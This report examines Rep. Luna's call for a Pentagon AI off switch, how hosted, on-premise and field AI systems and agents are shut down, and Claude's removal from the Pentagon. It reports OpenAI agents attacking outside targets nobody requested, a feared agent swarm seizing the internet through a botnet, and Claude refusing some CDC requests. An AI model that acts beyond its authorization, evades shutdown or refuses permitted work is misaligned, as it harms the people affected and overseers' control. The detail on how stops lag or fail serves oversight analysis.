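# Rep. Luna's call for the Pentagon to be able to shut off its AI immediately

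## What Luna asked for in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Florida, told Fox News that the Pentagon should be able to switch off the AI systems built into the country's defenses. An off switch, or kill switch, is any means by which an authorized person can stop an AI system. In practice it is a set of technical steps and permissions, rarely a single button. Such a demand applies to many kinds of systems, because the Pentagon, also now called the Department of War, uses AI ranging from commercial language models supplied by several companies to automated weapons that are decades older.

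Luna has represented Florida's 13th district since January 2023 and is an Air Force veteran, according to Surf Wiki's *Anna Paulina Luna*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The U.S. House of Representatives record of a hearing on 17 September 2025 lists her as a member of the Oversight Committee, which investigates how federal agencies do their work. At an earlier hearing of that committee, around June 2025, she predicted that AI would change life forever within ten years, said that it lacks a soul and empathy, and added that "we are not gods or God", according to the transcript on Dailymotion. Raw Story's *'Superhumans' are 'real concern'* reported that in the same remarks she also worried that rich people would have chips implanted in their brains. Those were broad fears, partly religious, about what AI would do to human beings. Her September 2026 request is much narrower and specific enough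 for an agency to carry out.

### The statement and who reported it

The detailed accounts of the interview come from Russian state media, which quote Fox News in translation, so Luna's exact English words are uncertain. How much the Pentagon would have to build depends on two or three of those words.

The fullest version of the demand is in RIA Novosti's *Конгрессвумен Луна призвала Пентагон обеспечить возможность отключения ИИ* (2026), which the Russian state news agency published at 1:55 p.m. Washington time the same day. In it, Luna wants the Pentagon to ensure that all the systems integrated into the present defense system have built-in safety measures, so that someone can turn them off immediately if needed. RIA's editors added the word "AI" to the quotation in brackets. RT's *Congresista pide al Pentágono incorporar un "interruptor de apagado"* (2026), from the Spanish service of the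 Russian state broadcaster, appeared about three hours later and links to the Fox clip. In its quotation, Luna asks for safety measures in the systems that form part of the current defense, so that there is an off switch. That quotation lacks the words for "all" and "immediately," though RT's own summary just above it includes "immediately."

Two more reports from that day offer limited further evidence. RT's *В США призвали Пентагон предусмотреть возможность немедленного отключения ИИ* (2026), from the broadcaster's Russian service, takes its quotation from RIA, so it isn't independent confirmation. Zvezda's *В Конгрессе потребовали от Пентагона гарантий мгновенного отключения ИИ*, from the Russian defense ministry's television channel, refers to urgently disabling all the neural networks in American defense infrastructure, but in the reporter's own words. It seems fairly safe to say that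 Luna asked for safeguards amounting to an off switch, but the claim that she wanted one that could shut down every system immediately rests mainly on a single translation.

According to Zvezda, Luna warned in the interview that nobody could stop an out-of-control AI by sending in a man with an automatic rifle to destroy it. In RT's Spanish version, the weapon is a machine gun, and the remark follows a claim that only AI can fight AI. The gun remark explains why Luna wanted safeguards built in beforehand, since force would come too late or have no target. The other claim is hard to reconcile with the demand for a shutoff. If only AI can fight AI, a military that turns off its own systems in an emergency also loses its only effective defense.

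RT reports that Luna also said the United States has to compete with China, because Beijing would in effect control the world if it reached an effective AI capability first. Luna wanted the military to keep up with China in AI and to be able to stop the systems it had built.

None of these reports mentions a letter to the Pentagon, a bill or a reply from the department, and no evidence of any of them has appeared since. There is also no evidence that Luna repeated the demand in October, though a letter from one congressional office can easily go unreported.

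### Why it came that day

The interview came at the end of a bad week for the AI industry's reputation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a company builds the basic model from vast amounts of data. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes the opening of the post, which accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human.

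Coxon's resignation might have been forgotten in a day or two without a response from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years. RIA Novosti reports his estimate as 10%, while Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, reports it as above 10%. (The year 2030 in that headline comes from Coxon's warning about the end of the decade.) The estimate is Hubinger's personal judgment, not derived from a measurement, and it concerns AI in general rather than the danger of the Pentagon's systems.

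Then, on Saturday the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), asking companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

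The essay's remedy has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
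3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but that an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

The other companies' leaders agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Isaac (2026), in the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, wrote that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical. Karpf granted that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares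 to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself.

Zvezda presents Luna's remarks as a comment on Amodei's essay, while RIA and RT only report the two events together. The timing makes the link likely, but the proposals differ. Amodei's three steps govern how companies build and check new models, and a company could follow all of them without giving any customer a way to stop a model already in use. Luna wants the Pentagon, as a customer, to be able to shut off systems already in service, which would not slow the companies down.

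### The response in Washington

President Donald Trump had already blamed "very negative forces" over the weekend for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Monday 14 September, he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in posts quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

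Congressional leaders were milder but no more eager to legislate. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He said on Tuesday that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. He also announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on an AI bill but did not know whether it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing that would reach a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, doubted that the two parties would agree. Retiring Republican senator Thom Tillis objected to the word "hoax", but he too wanted the industry to write the first rules.

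They also had little time, because the House was due to be in recess from the end of that week until early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

These leaders were responding to the industry, though, not to Luna. Johnson's objection to a moratorium does not apply to an off switch for military systems, which would not slow development, and Luna had made the same argument about China. Congress could in principle have acted on her demand while refusing to regulate the companies at all.

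The bills under discussion that week took a civilian approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks. Trahan praised their bill for keeping AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program at the Energy Department that would examine loss of control among other dangers. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, was the closest to Luna's idea. According to a summary from Lieu's office, it would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems. Luna wanted to place that duty on the Pentagon instead.

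In November, Amodei's second essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken toward them.

### What there is to switch off

A picture of one machine with one plug is misleading here, and a few terms show why.

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference. Stopping a model therefore means at least stopping inference on a particular set of computers. Deleting the weights from those computers prevents a restart from that copy but does not affect other copies.

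How a model can be shut off depends largely on whose computers it runs on. A hosted model runs on machines belonging to its supplier or a cloud company, and the user reaches it over a network. The supplier can refuse the user's requests, or the user can block the traffic. Either step ends the user's work with the model, but the model keeps running for everyone else. If the user has a copy of the weights on its own machines, the supplier may have no way to shut the model off, and the user has to do it. The same is true of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, and of small ones.

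Agents make shutting off AI harder. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little supervision. If an officer cuts off the model behind an agent that is halfway through updating the settings on two hundred servers, the agent will send no further instructions, but a hundred servers will have new settings and a hundred will have old ones. Any program the agent started may still be running. To stop the agent completely, someone would also have to withdraw its passwords and permissions, find and end those programs, and decide whether to undo the changes already made.

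Set against all this, even the fuller wording in RIA's report leaves most of the design undecided. The gaps come down to four questions.

1. Who may order the stop? In neither translated quotation does Luna name anyone. It could be the operator at the console, a commander, the secretary who runs the department, the president, or the supplier. Whoever it is also has to judge when the need has arisen, since Luna gave no threshold. If many people hold that power, a mistake or an intruder can shut down a system in the middle of a fight; if only one person holds it, the order may arrive late.

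2. What exactly stops? Taken literally, all systems would include both a model that drafts memos and the software that aims an interceptor missile. And for any one of them the order might end inference, close one user's access, take away an agent's tools or erase the weights, which are different acts with different results.

3. How long does it take? For a weapon that is about to fire, immediately has to mean seconds. An administrator may block a hosted model quickly too, but tracking down every program that depends on it is a far longer job, and an order can count as obeyed at either point.

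4. What does the work afterwards? Something has to take over: people, older software or another model. This is the fallback, and without one the person with the authority to stop a system may not dare to use it. Neither quotation mentions a fallback, although Luna's remark that only AI can fight AI implies that for some tasks people with older tools would not be enough.

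## Commercial AI models on Pentagon networks, and how one is stopped

Shutting off GenAI.mil would affect more people at the Pentagon than shutting off any other AI system. Service members, civilian employees and contractors use the website to access commercial chatbots for office work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). All three have clearance for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified data.

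Officials disagree about how many people use GenAI.mil. On 22 September, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Before the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used any generative AI, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol's total, which was probably out of date. A shutdown would most affect the half million near-daily users, because their work would change immediately.

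The counts of agents are even less reliable, and anyone who had to stop every agent would need a better list. In the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which announced new supplier agreements that spring, the Pentagon credited GenAI.mil's users with "hundreds of thousands of agents" in five months. Harper noted that another senior official had put the number at 100,000. In September, an official with access to the platform said they could not build agents on it at all, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, although the platform's own task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July. The word "agent" may also cover some very simple tools. ChatGPT's version for the Pentagon lets users set up custom chatbots, and if the earlier counts include Gemini's equivalent, many of those agents do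 nothing until someone opens them.

### Classified networks and Maven

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put commercial AI on its classified networks, and Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for information up to secret, and Impact Level 7, for more restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

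The eight suppliers do not necessarily provide one model each. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, make the chatbots already on GenAI.mil. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computers that can run other companies' models, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July. Stopping one model may therefore require action by both the company that made it and the company that owns the computers it runs on. Much of this had yet to happen in September, when Mazol said the department was going to spread frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks.

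One classified use was well under way, though. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Its use has also spread to other areas, including logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

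Maven is a platform that uses several models, so an order to "switch off Maven" is ambiguous. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that its users had newer versions of ChatGPT and also Grok. The Pentagon also develops its own algorithms for the platform. Cutting off ChatGPT and Grok would remove the language models but leave the data feeds and other algorithms working. Shutting down the whole platform would also take those feeds and algorithms away from people who had never used a chatbot.

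### The office in charge and the missing list

The Super Intelligence Office brings these tools into service. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026, and its existing programs continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The name follows a September order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". It does not mean that the office has, or is building, superintelligence in the usual sense.

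Stanley still runs the office, whose redesigned website names only him and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program, as Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), and an anonymous source said that the previous director, an Army colonel, no longer had the job. Maven's director is presumably one of the first people a commander would need in a shutdown. The department may well know internally who that is, but members of Congress who wanted to ask how a shutdown would work could not look up the name.

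The Pentagon also has not finished defining which of its offices are responsible for what in AI work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in March 2022 that it do so, and the Pentagon agreed. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating a document that defines these responsibilities and expected to finish by April 2027, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The document is about cooperation on AI in general and may not mention shutdowns, but an order to stop a system used by all the services would have to pass between the offices it covers.

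There is no complete public inventory of the Pentagon's AI. Other federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore left it out of a count that found 1,110 uses at 11 other agencies in 2024. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's internal inventory excluded classified activities, which is where the most consequential systems are. The Pentagon later drew up a plan for completing the inventory, and GAO accepted the plan and closed its recommendation on the issue, but GAO mentions no finished inventory in its notes.

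The contracts are not public either. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the secretary on 6 July that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the eight agreements beyond their permission for all "lawful operational use". She requested the full text by 20 July, along with details of any AI used to choose targets. Her long list of questions did not cover how the Pentagon would switch a model off or whether the supplier had to help.

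### Stopping a hosted model, step by step

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a shutdown procedure for any of these models. Hosted software works in much the same way everywhere, though, and that settles most of the steps. Suppose that one hosted model serves people who chat with it, a planning program that sends it reports to summarize, and some agents. Going from the mildest step to the most drastic:

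1. Close the user accounts. The Pentagon's own administrators can do this, one person at a time or for everyone at once by shutting the login page. People lose the chat window, although a session that is already open may last until its login expires. The planning program and the agents notice nothing, since they don't log in as people.

2. Revoke the keys. A program that uses a hosted model sends a secret string of characters, called an API key, with each request, and the supplier's computers refuse requests without a valid one. Pentagon administrators can cancel the keys that they manage, and the supplier or cloud company can cancel all of them. Requests already in progress usually run to the end. A key that nobody wrote down keeps working until someone closes the whole account behind it.

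3. End the running agents. The program around the model still runs and still holds passwords to mailboxes, files and databases. Whoever operates the computer with that program on it has to end it. That may be a unit's technical staff or a contractor such as Palantir. The people in charge of the mailboxes and databases then have to withdraw the agent's permissions. Jobs that the agent scheduled for tonight will run tonight unless someone finds them.

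4. Stop inference. This is up to whoever runs the computers, usually the cloud company or the supplier, and Pentagon officials may only be able to request it. Ending the model's program once is often not enough, because cloud software restarts crashed programs automatically. The operator has to set the number of running copies to zero, in every data center that serves the Pentagon. Copies for other customers go on running elsewhere. The weights stay on disk, so the operator can also bring the model back fairly quickly.

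5. Cut the machines off. Network staff can block all traffic to them, and people in the data center can turn off the power. Blocking traffic isolates a machine without stopping it: it goes on computing, and staff can no longer see what it is doing or send it commands from a distance. Either measure also takes down everything else that shares those machines.

That sequence is wrong for an emergency. If agents are doing damage, the quickest way to stop them is normally to revoke their permissions or block their network access before dealing with the chat accounts.

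The second step matters far more for Maven than for GenAI.mil. The official who could not build agents also told Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no API access, in which case there would be few keys to revoke. Maven is software that calls models, so it needs keys or something like them to get answers. But the Pentagon wants to be able to swap suppliers easily, and engineers often build such systems so that a request that fails with one model goes automatically to another. If Maven works that way and an administrator cuts off ChatGPT because of a bad instruction in the planning software, Grok will carry out the same instruction. Having several models, as Michael wants, makes sense as protection against losing one, but it also means that an administrator has to decide whether to stop a model or a task.

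OpenAI has published more than most suppliers about who controls its deployed models. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published at the end of February, describes a cloud-only deployment on classified networks. OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the protective software around the model, and can update its classifiers, which screen how people use the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use it. On that description, OpenAI's staff control the fourth step, or nearly control it, and can restrict what the model does without stopping it. The company also wrote that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but that is a legal remedy, poorly suited to stopping an agent that is deleting files. The contract passages that OpenAI published don't name anyone who may stop the model in an emergency. Even if OpenAI's staff have the technical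 means to stop it, they may not be permitted to use them, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 limits suppliers' freedom to disable military systems.

### Models on the Pentagon's own computers

A model used for classified work can still be hosted, as it is under OpenAI's agreement, rather than run on isolated government computers. Where the Pentagon does hold the weights on its own isolated computers, its staff can carry out all five steps, including cutting the power, without consent from the supplier or anyone else.

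Isolating a network is a nearly ideal way to make a model easy to shut off in a single room, but it makes a general shutdown harder. An administrator in Washington can't remotely control a network with no outside connection, so an order to stop has to go by telephone or message to the staff of every site, and somebody has to check that each site obeyed. Administrators also need to know where every copy of the model's weights is, including the backups.

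More of the Pentagon's AI may move in this direction. Mazol told the September conference that the department was seeking money from Congress for a program called AI Arsenal, which would build data centers that the government owns and contractors operate. He gave security as the reason, because the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. He did not present the program as a way to stop models, but it would put the machines under the Pentagon's authority, although company employees would still run them under a different contract.

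### Models on field devices

Mazol also wanted computing power in containers "at the edge", meaning with the troops, where a stop order may be hard to deliver. Companies already sell AI for such places. In October 2026 the company OKSI and a division of the chipmaker Qualcomm announced software that recognizes objects and navigates on a processor aboard an uncrewed aircraft, intended for areas with poor communications, according to a notice republished by Soldier Systems (2026). The software doesn't use a distant model, so nobody can stop it by revoking access to one. It can be stopped remotely only by radio command, and buyers want it for places where radio fails.

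Engineers can make a device's permission to operate expire, so that it stops by itself unless it receives a fresh signal every few minutes. The device then stops if its owner loses contact with it, but an enemy with a jammer can stop it too, and perhaps a whole fleet along with it. Without the timer, jamming doesn't halt the device, but its owner can't halt it either while the jamming lasts. A long timer is only a compromise between the two. Which failure is worse depends on what the device does. A short timer seems fine for a camera drone that might stray, but it could be fatal for a device that protects a convoy.

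Stopping an AI system may also have to mean something less than shutting it off. On 19 November, Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk cargo helicopter in Tennessee under the control of its automatic pilot, and operators more than 45 nautical miles away ordered it to loiter or hold, according to the company's release on Soldier Systems. Unlike a chatbot, the automatic pilot is deterministic, according to the company, so the same inputs should always lead to the same behavior. It can fly without constant contact with the ground. An order to hold interrupts the mission but leaves the software flying the aircraft, because cutting it off in midair with no pilot aboard would cause a crash. The operator therefore relies on the automatic pilot to carry out the order, which is acceptable if the problem is with the mission but doesn't help if the automatic pilot itself is at fault. Weapons pose the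 same problem and leave less time to solve it.

OpenAI avoids these problems by refusing to put its models on field devices. Its stated reason is that such devices could make autonomous weapons possible, but the refusal also means that the fourth step can be applied to every copy of its models for the Pentagon.

### What happens before the stop takes effect

AI agents can take many actions before an order to stop them takes effect. Suppose 1,000 agents each take one action every 10 seconds, such as sending a message or changing a record. Together they take 6,000 actions a minute. If revoking their access takes five minutes, they take 30,000 more actions after someone gives the order. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual Pentagon system.

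At the same rate, shortening the shutdown from five minutes to 30 seconds would cut the total from 30,000 actions to 3,000. But if people also needed ten minutes to notice the problem and decide what to do, the agents would take 60,000 actions before the shutdown began, so a faster shutdown would reduce only the smaller part of the damage. Limiting what the agents may do helps more than faster detection or a faster shutdown. If only 50 of the 1,000 agents can change or send anything, and an administrator withdraws their permissions within 30 seconds, those 50 take only 150 actions in that time. To do this, the administrator needs a list, made beforehand, of which agents have those permissions.

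Stopping the agents doesn't undo any of those actions. Messages they sent are still in people's inboxes, and records they changed stay changed. To repair the damage, staff need a log of what each agent did and a backup from before it went wrong. They can't simply restore the backup, because that would also erase correct entries people have made since. Some damage can't be repaired, such as when secrets have left the network or supplies have already shipped.

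Errors in text are harder to trace than changed records. If a language model summarizes an intelligence report incorrectly and an analyst copies the summary into a plan, switching off the model does not correct the plan or warn anyone who has read it. For a system used in targeting, finding every document that relied on the faulty model could be more urgent than shutting the model down.

### Keeping a fallback that works

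Michael thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on Anthropic's Claude, apart from its dispute with the company. With several models in place, another can take over when one fails, which is a decent fallback for the loss of a single supplier. Having several models does not help if the order is to stop all of them, as in the fullest version of Luna's demand, or if an enemy has found a weakness they share.

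Even switching from one model to another requires spare computers, which are scarce. Stanley told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because "we don't have the capacity." If half a million daily users of several models all had to switch to one, it might become very slow just when people needed it.

Older software is the next candidate for a fallback. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. But an old system can serve as a fallback only while someone maintains it, keeps its data current and knows how to use it. Once the last contract for it ends, the Pentagon can't restore it quickly.

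That leaves people to do the work. The 13,000 targets in 38 days come to about 340 a day, and a staff that suddenly lost Maven could hardly keep up that pace by hand. Commanders would have to accept fewer strikes or, worse, less checking of each one. People also lose skills they don't use. One official told Vincent that their team isn't allowed to bring them any product that hasn't been through AI at least once. The rule had a reasonable purpose, which was to make the staff learn a new skill. But a team that works this way for two years may find it hard to write the same product without AI once someone switches it off.

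A fairly cheap remedy is to schedule a day when the unit works with the model turned off. The staff would find any planning program that crashes without the model and any analyst who no longer has a login for the old database. They would also learn how much slower they are without the model, so a commander can judge whether a shutdown is worth the delay.

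## The removal of Anthropic's Claude from the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, whose model Claude was then in use in the Pentagon's classified systems. The order arose from a dispute over contract terms; Claude had not malfunctioned. Civilian agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon had six months and took about seven. This is the closest thing to a real test of removing a widely used AI model from US defense, though nobody planned it as one.

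### The dispute

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic, working with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, was the first company to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its usual terms and allowed, for example, the use of Claude in offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that attack without human control. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her 27 August ruling in one of the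 two lawsuits that followed.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also worried that the surveillance it feared could be legal, because the law was not written with AI in mind.

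The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having a say at all. A senior official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that the two limits left a large gray area. The official said the department could not work with a company it had to consult case by case, or with a model that might unexpectedly refuse a task. Under secretary Emil Michael later declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. That would work poorly in the middle of a battle, whatever one thinks of the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never tried to restrict a particular operation, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

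On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened two penalties that were hard to reconcile: labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and invoking the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as so essential to national security that the government could compel Anthropic to supply it. Amodei refused. Trump posted his order 73 minutes before the deadline, and Hegseth announced the label a little over an hour after that.

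In law, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a sensitive government system. The government normally reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from its national security systems, but Hegseth went further and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

### An off switch that the supplier did not have

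Michael argued for the label in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, partly on the grounds that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" Claude, or alter its behavior, during a military operation. Six months later, Luna worried instead that nobody would be able to stop the military's AI.

The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted him. After Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. It also cannot see what military users type. Anthropic cannot update a copy that is already running, so it has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government version includes software that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot intervene. The two limits were therefore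 contractual promises that the company had no technical way to enforce. The government did not dispute any of this and backed away from its claim about hidden access.

The memorandum fell back on the argument that the supplier couldn't be trusted. A supplier that can't alter the current model still makes the next one, and could in principle hide something in it. The memorandum didn't explain why the Pentagon's own testing would fail to catch this. Tests do miss things, so the worry has some basis, but it applies equally to ChatGPT or Grok, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

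The government also cited two incidents, but both are weak evidence. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At some point, an Anthropic executive also questioned a software vendor about Claude's part in a military operation, which Michael took as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

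The customer controlled whether Claude was shut off, unlike with the models OpenAI runs for the Pentagon. The president and the secretary could order a shutdown, and the people who could carry it out worked for the Pentagon, its cloud companies and Palantir. But the fear that a supplier could switch off military AI persisted despite the evidence against it, and in June it shaped a presidential memorandum on who may disable these systems.

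### Cut off in days, replaced in months

Agencies that were willing to go without Claude cut it off quickly. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management told its employees that it had already blocked Claude. The Treasury announced its own ban on Monday 2 March, and by the end of that week nobody there could use Anthropic's models. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on Tuesday 3 March, and the leaders of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks on all users. Most of these measures involved closing accounts or blocking traffic, which can be done quickly with a hosted model.

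Some agencies began cutting off Claude before they knew what depended on it. On 2 March, three days after the order to stop, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." Blocking staff access also may not have stopped every program that called Claude. The State Department also told its staff to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, which means checking other companies' products one by one.

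Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that ten companies backed by J2 Ventures had also backed off using Claude for defense work but were still looking for a replacement. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defense start-ups, said this within about a week of the order.

The Pentagon itself chose to remove Claude gradually. Before the order, the official who spoke to Axios had insisted on an "orderly replacement" if the department dropped Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders realizing how indispensable the company had become and what it would mean to lose access. Trump's post therefore made an exception for agencies such as the Pentagon, which Hegseth's post limited to "no more than six months." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave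 every part of the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and extended the ban to contractors' current and future contracts.

The two deadlines fell on 27 August and 1 September. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was done and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, so the remaining tenth was either late or had been given an extension. The lawsuits may also have made the deadline less clear, since Lin had suspended the label in March. Michael did not say what the 90% measured, which could be systems, users or the volume of requests. The last tenth of a migration is often work that people have put off because it is hard.

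On 11 October, 226 days after the order, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If the Pentagon met Michael's target, the replacement took at most 215 days. Around the time of the order, a commentator on PBS had expected rivals to need six to nine months to pick up some of Anthropic's business, which turned out to be about right.

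The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude without losing the work that depended on it. This is almost no evidence of how long it would need just to cut a model off, because it chose not to try. *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Lin's remark in March that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." She was legally right, and the civilian agencies had shown that the technical part could be fast. However, they had far less depending on the model, and none of them was using it to fight a war. For a classified system like Maven, the best guess is that administrators could have stopped the model's answers within hours or days and then spent weeks finding out which functions had stopped working as a result.

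Another reason not to treat the seven months as the time needed for an emergency stop is that Claude kept working throughout. Engineers could fall back on it while they tested its successors, which they couldn't do if they had shut it off because it had become dangerous.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States had begun its air attack on Iran by 2 March, when WBUR broadcast *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026). The Republic reported that the military used systems containing Claude in that war. On 17 March, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department would need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

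The Pentagon's use of Claude in combat did not breach Trump's order, since it fell within the six months the order allowed. But it was hard to reconcile with the label, because the Pentagon was telling a court at the same time that Anthropic might sabotage its systems. Anthropic's lawyers emphasized this contradiction, and Lin noted another. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract that "we are very close here."

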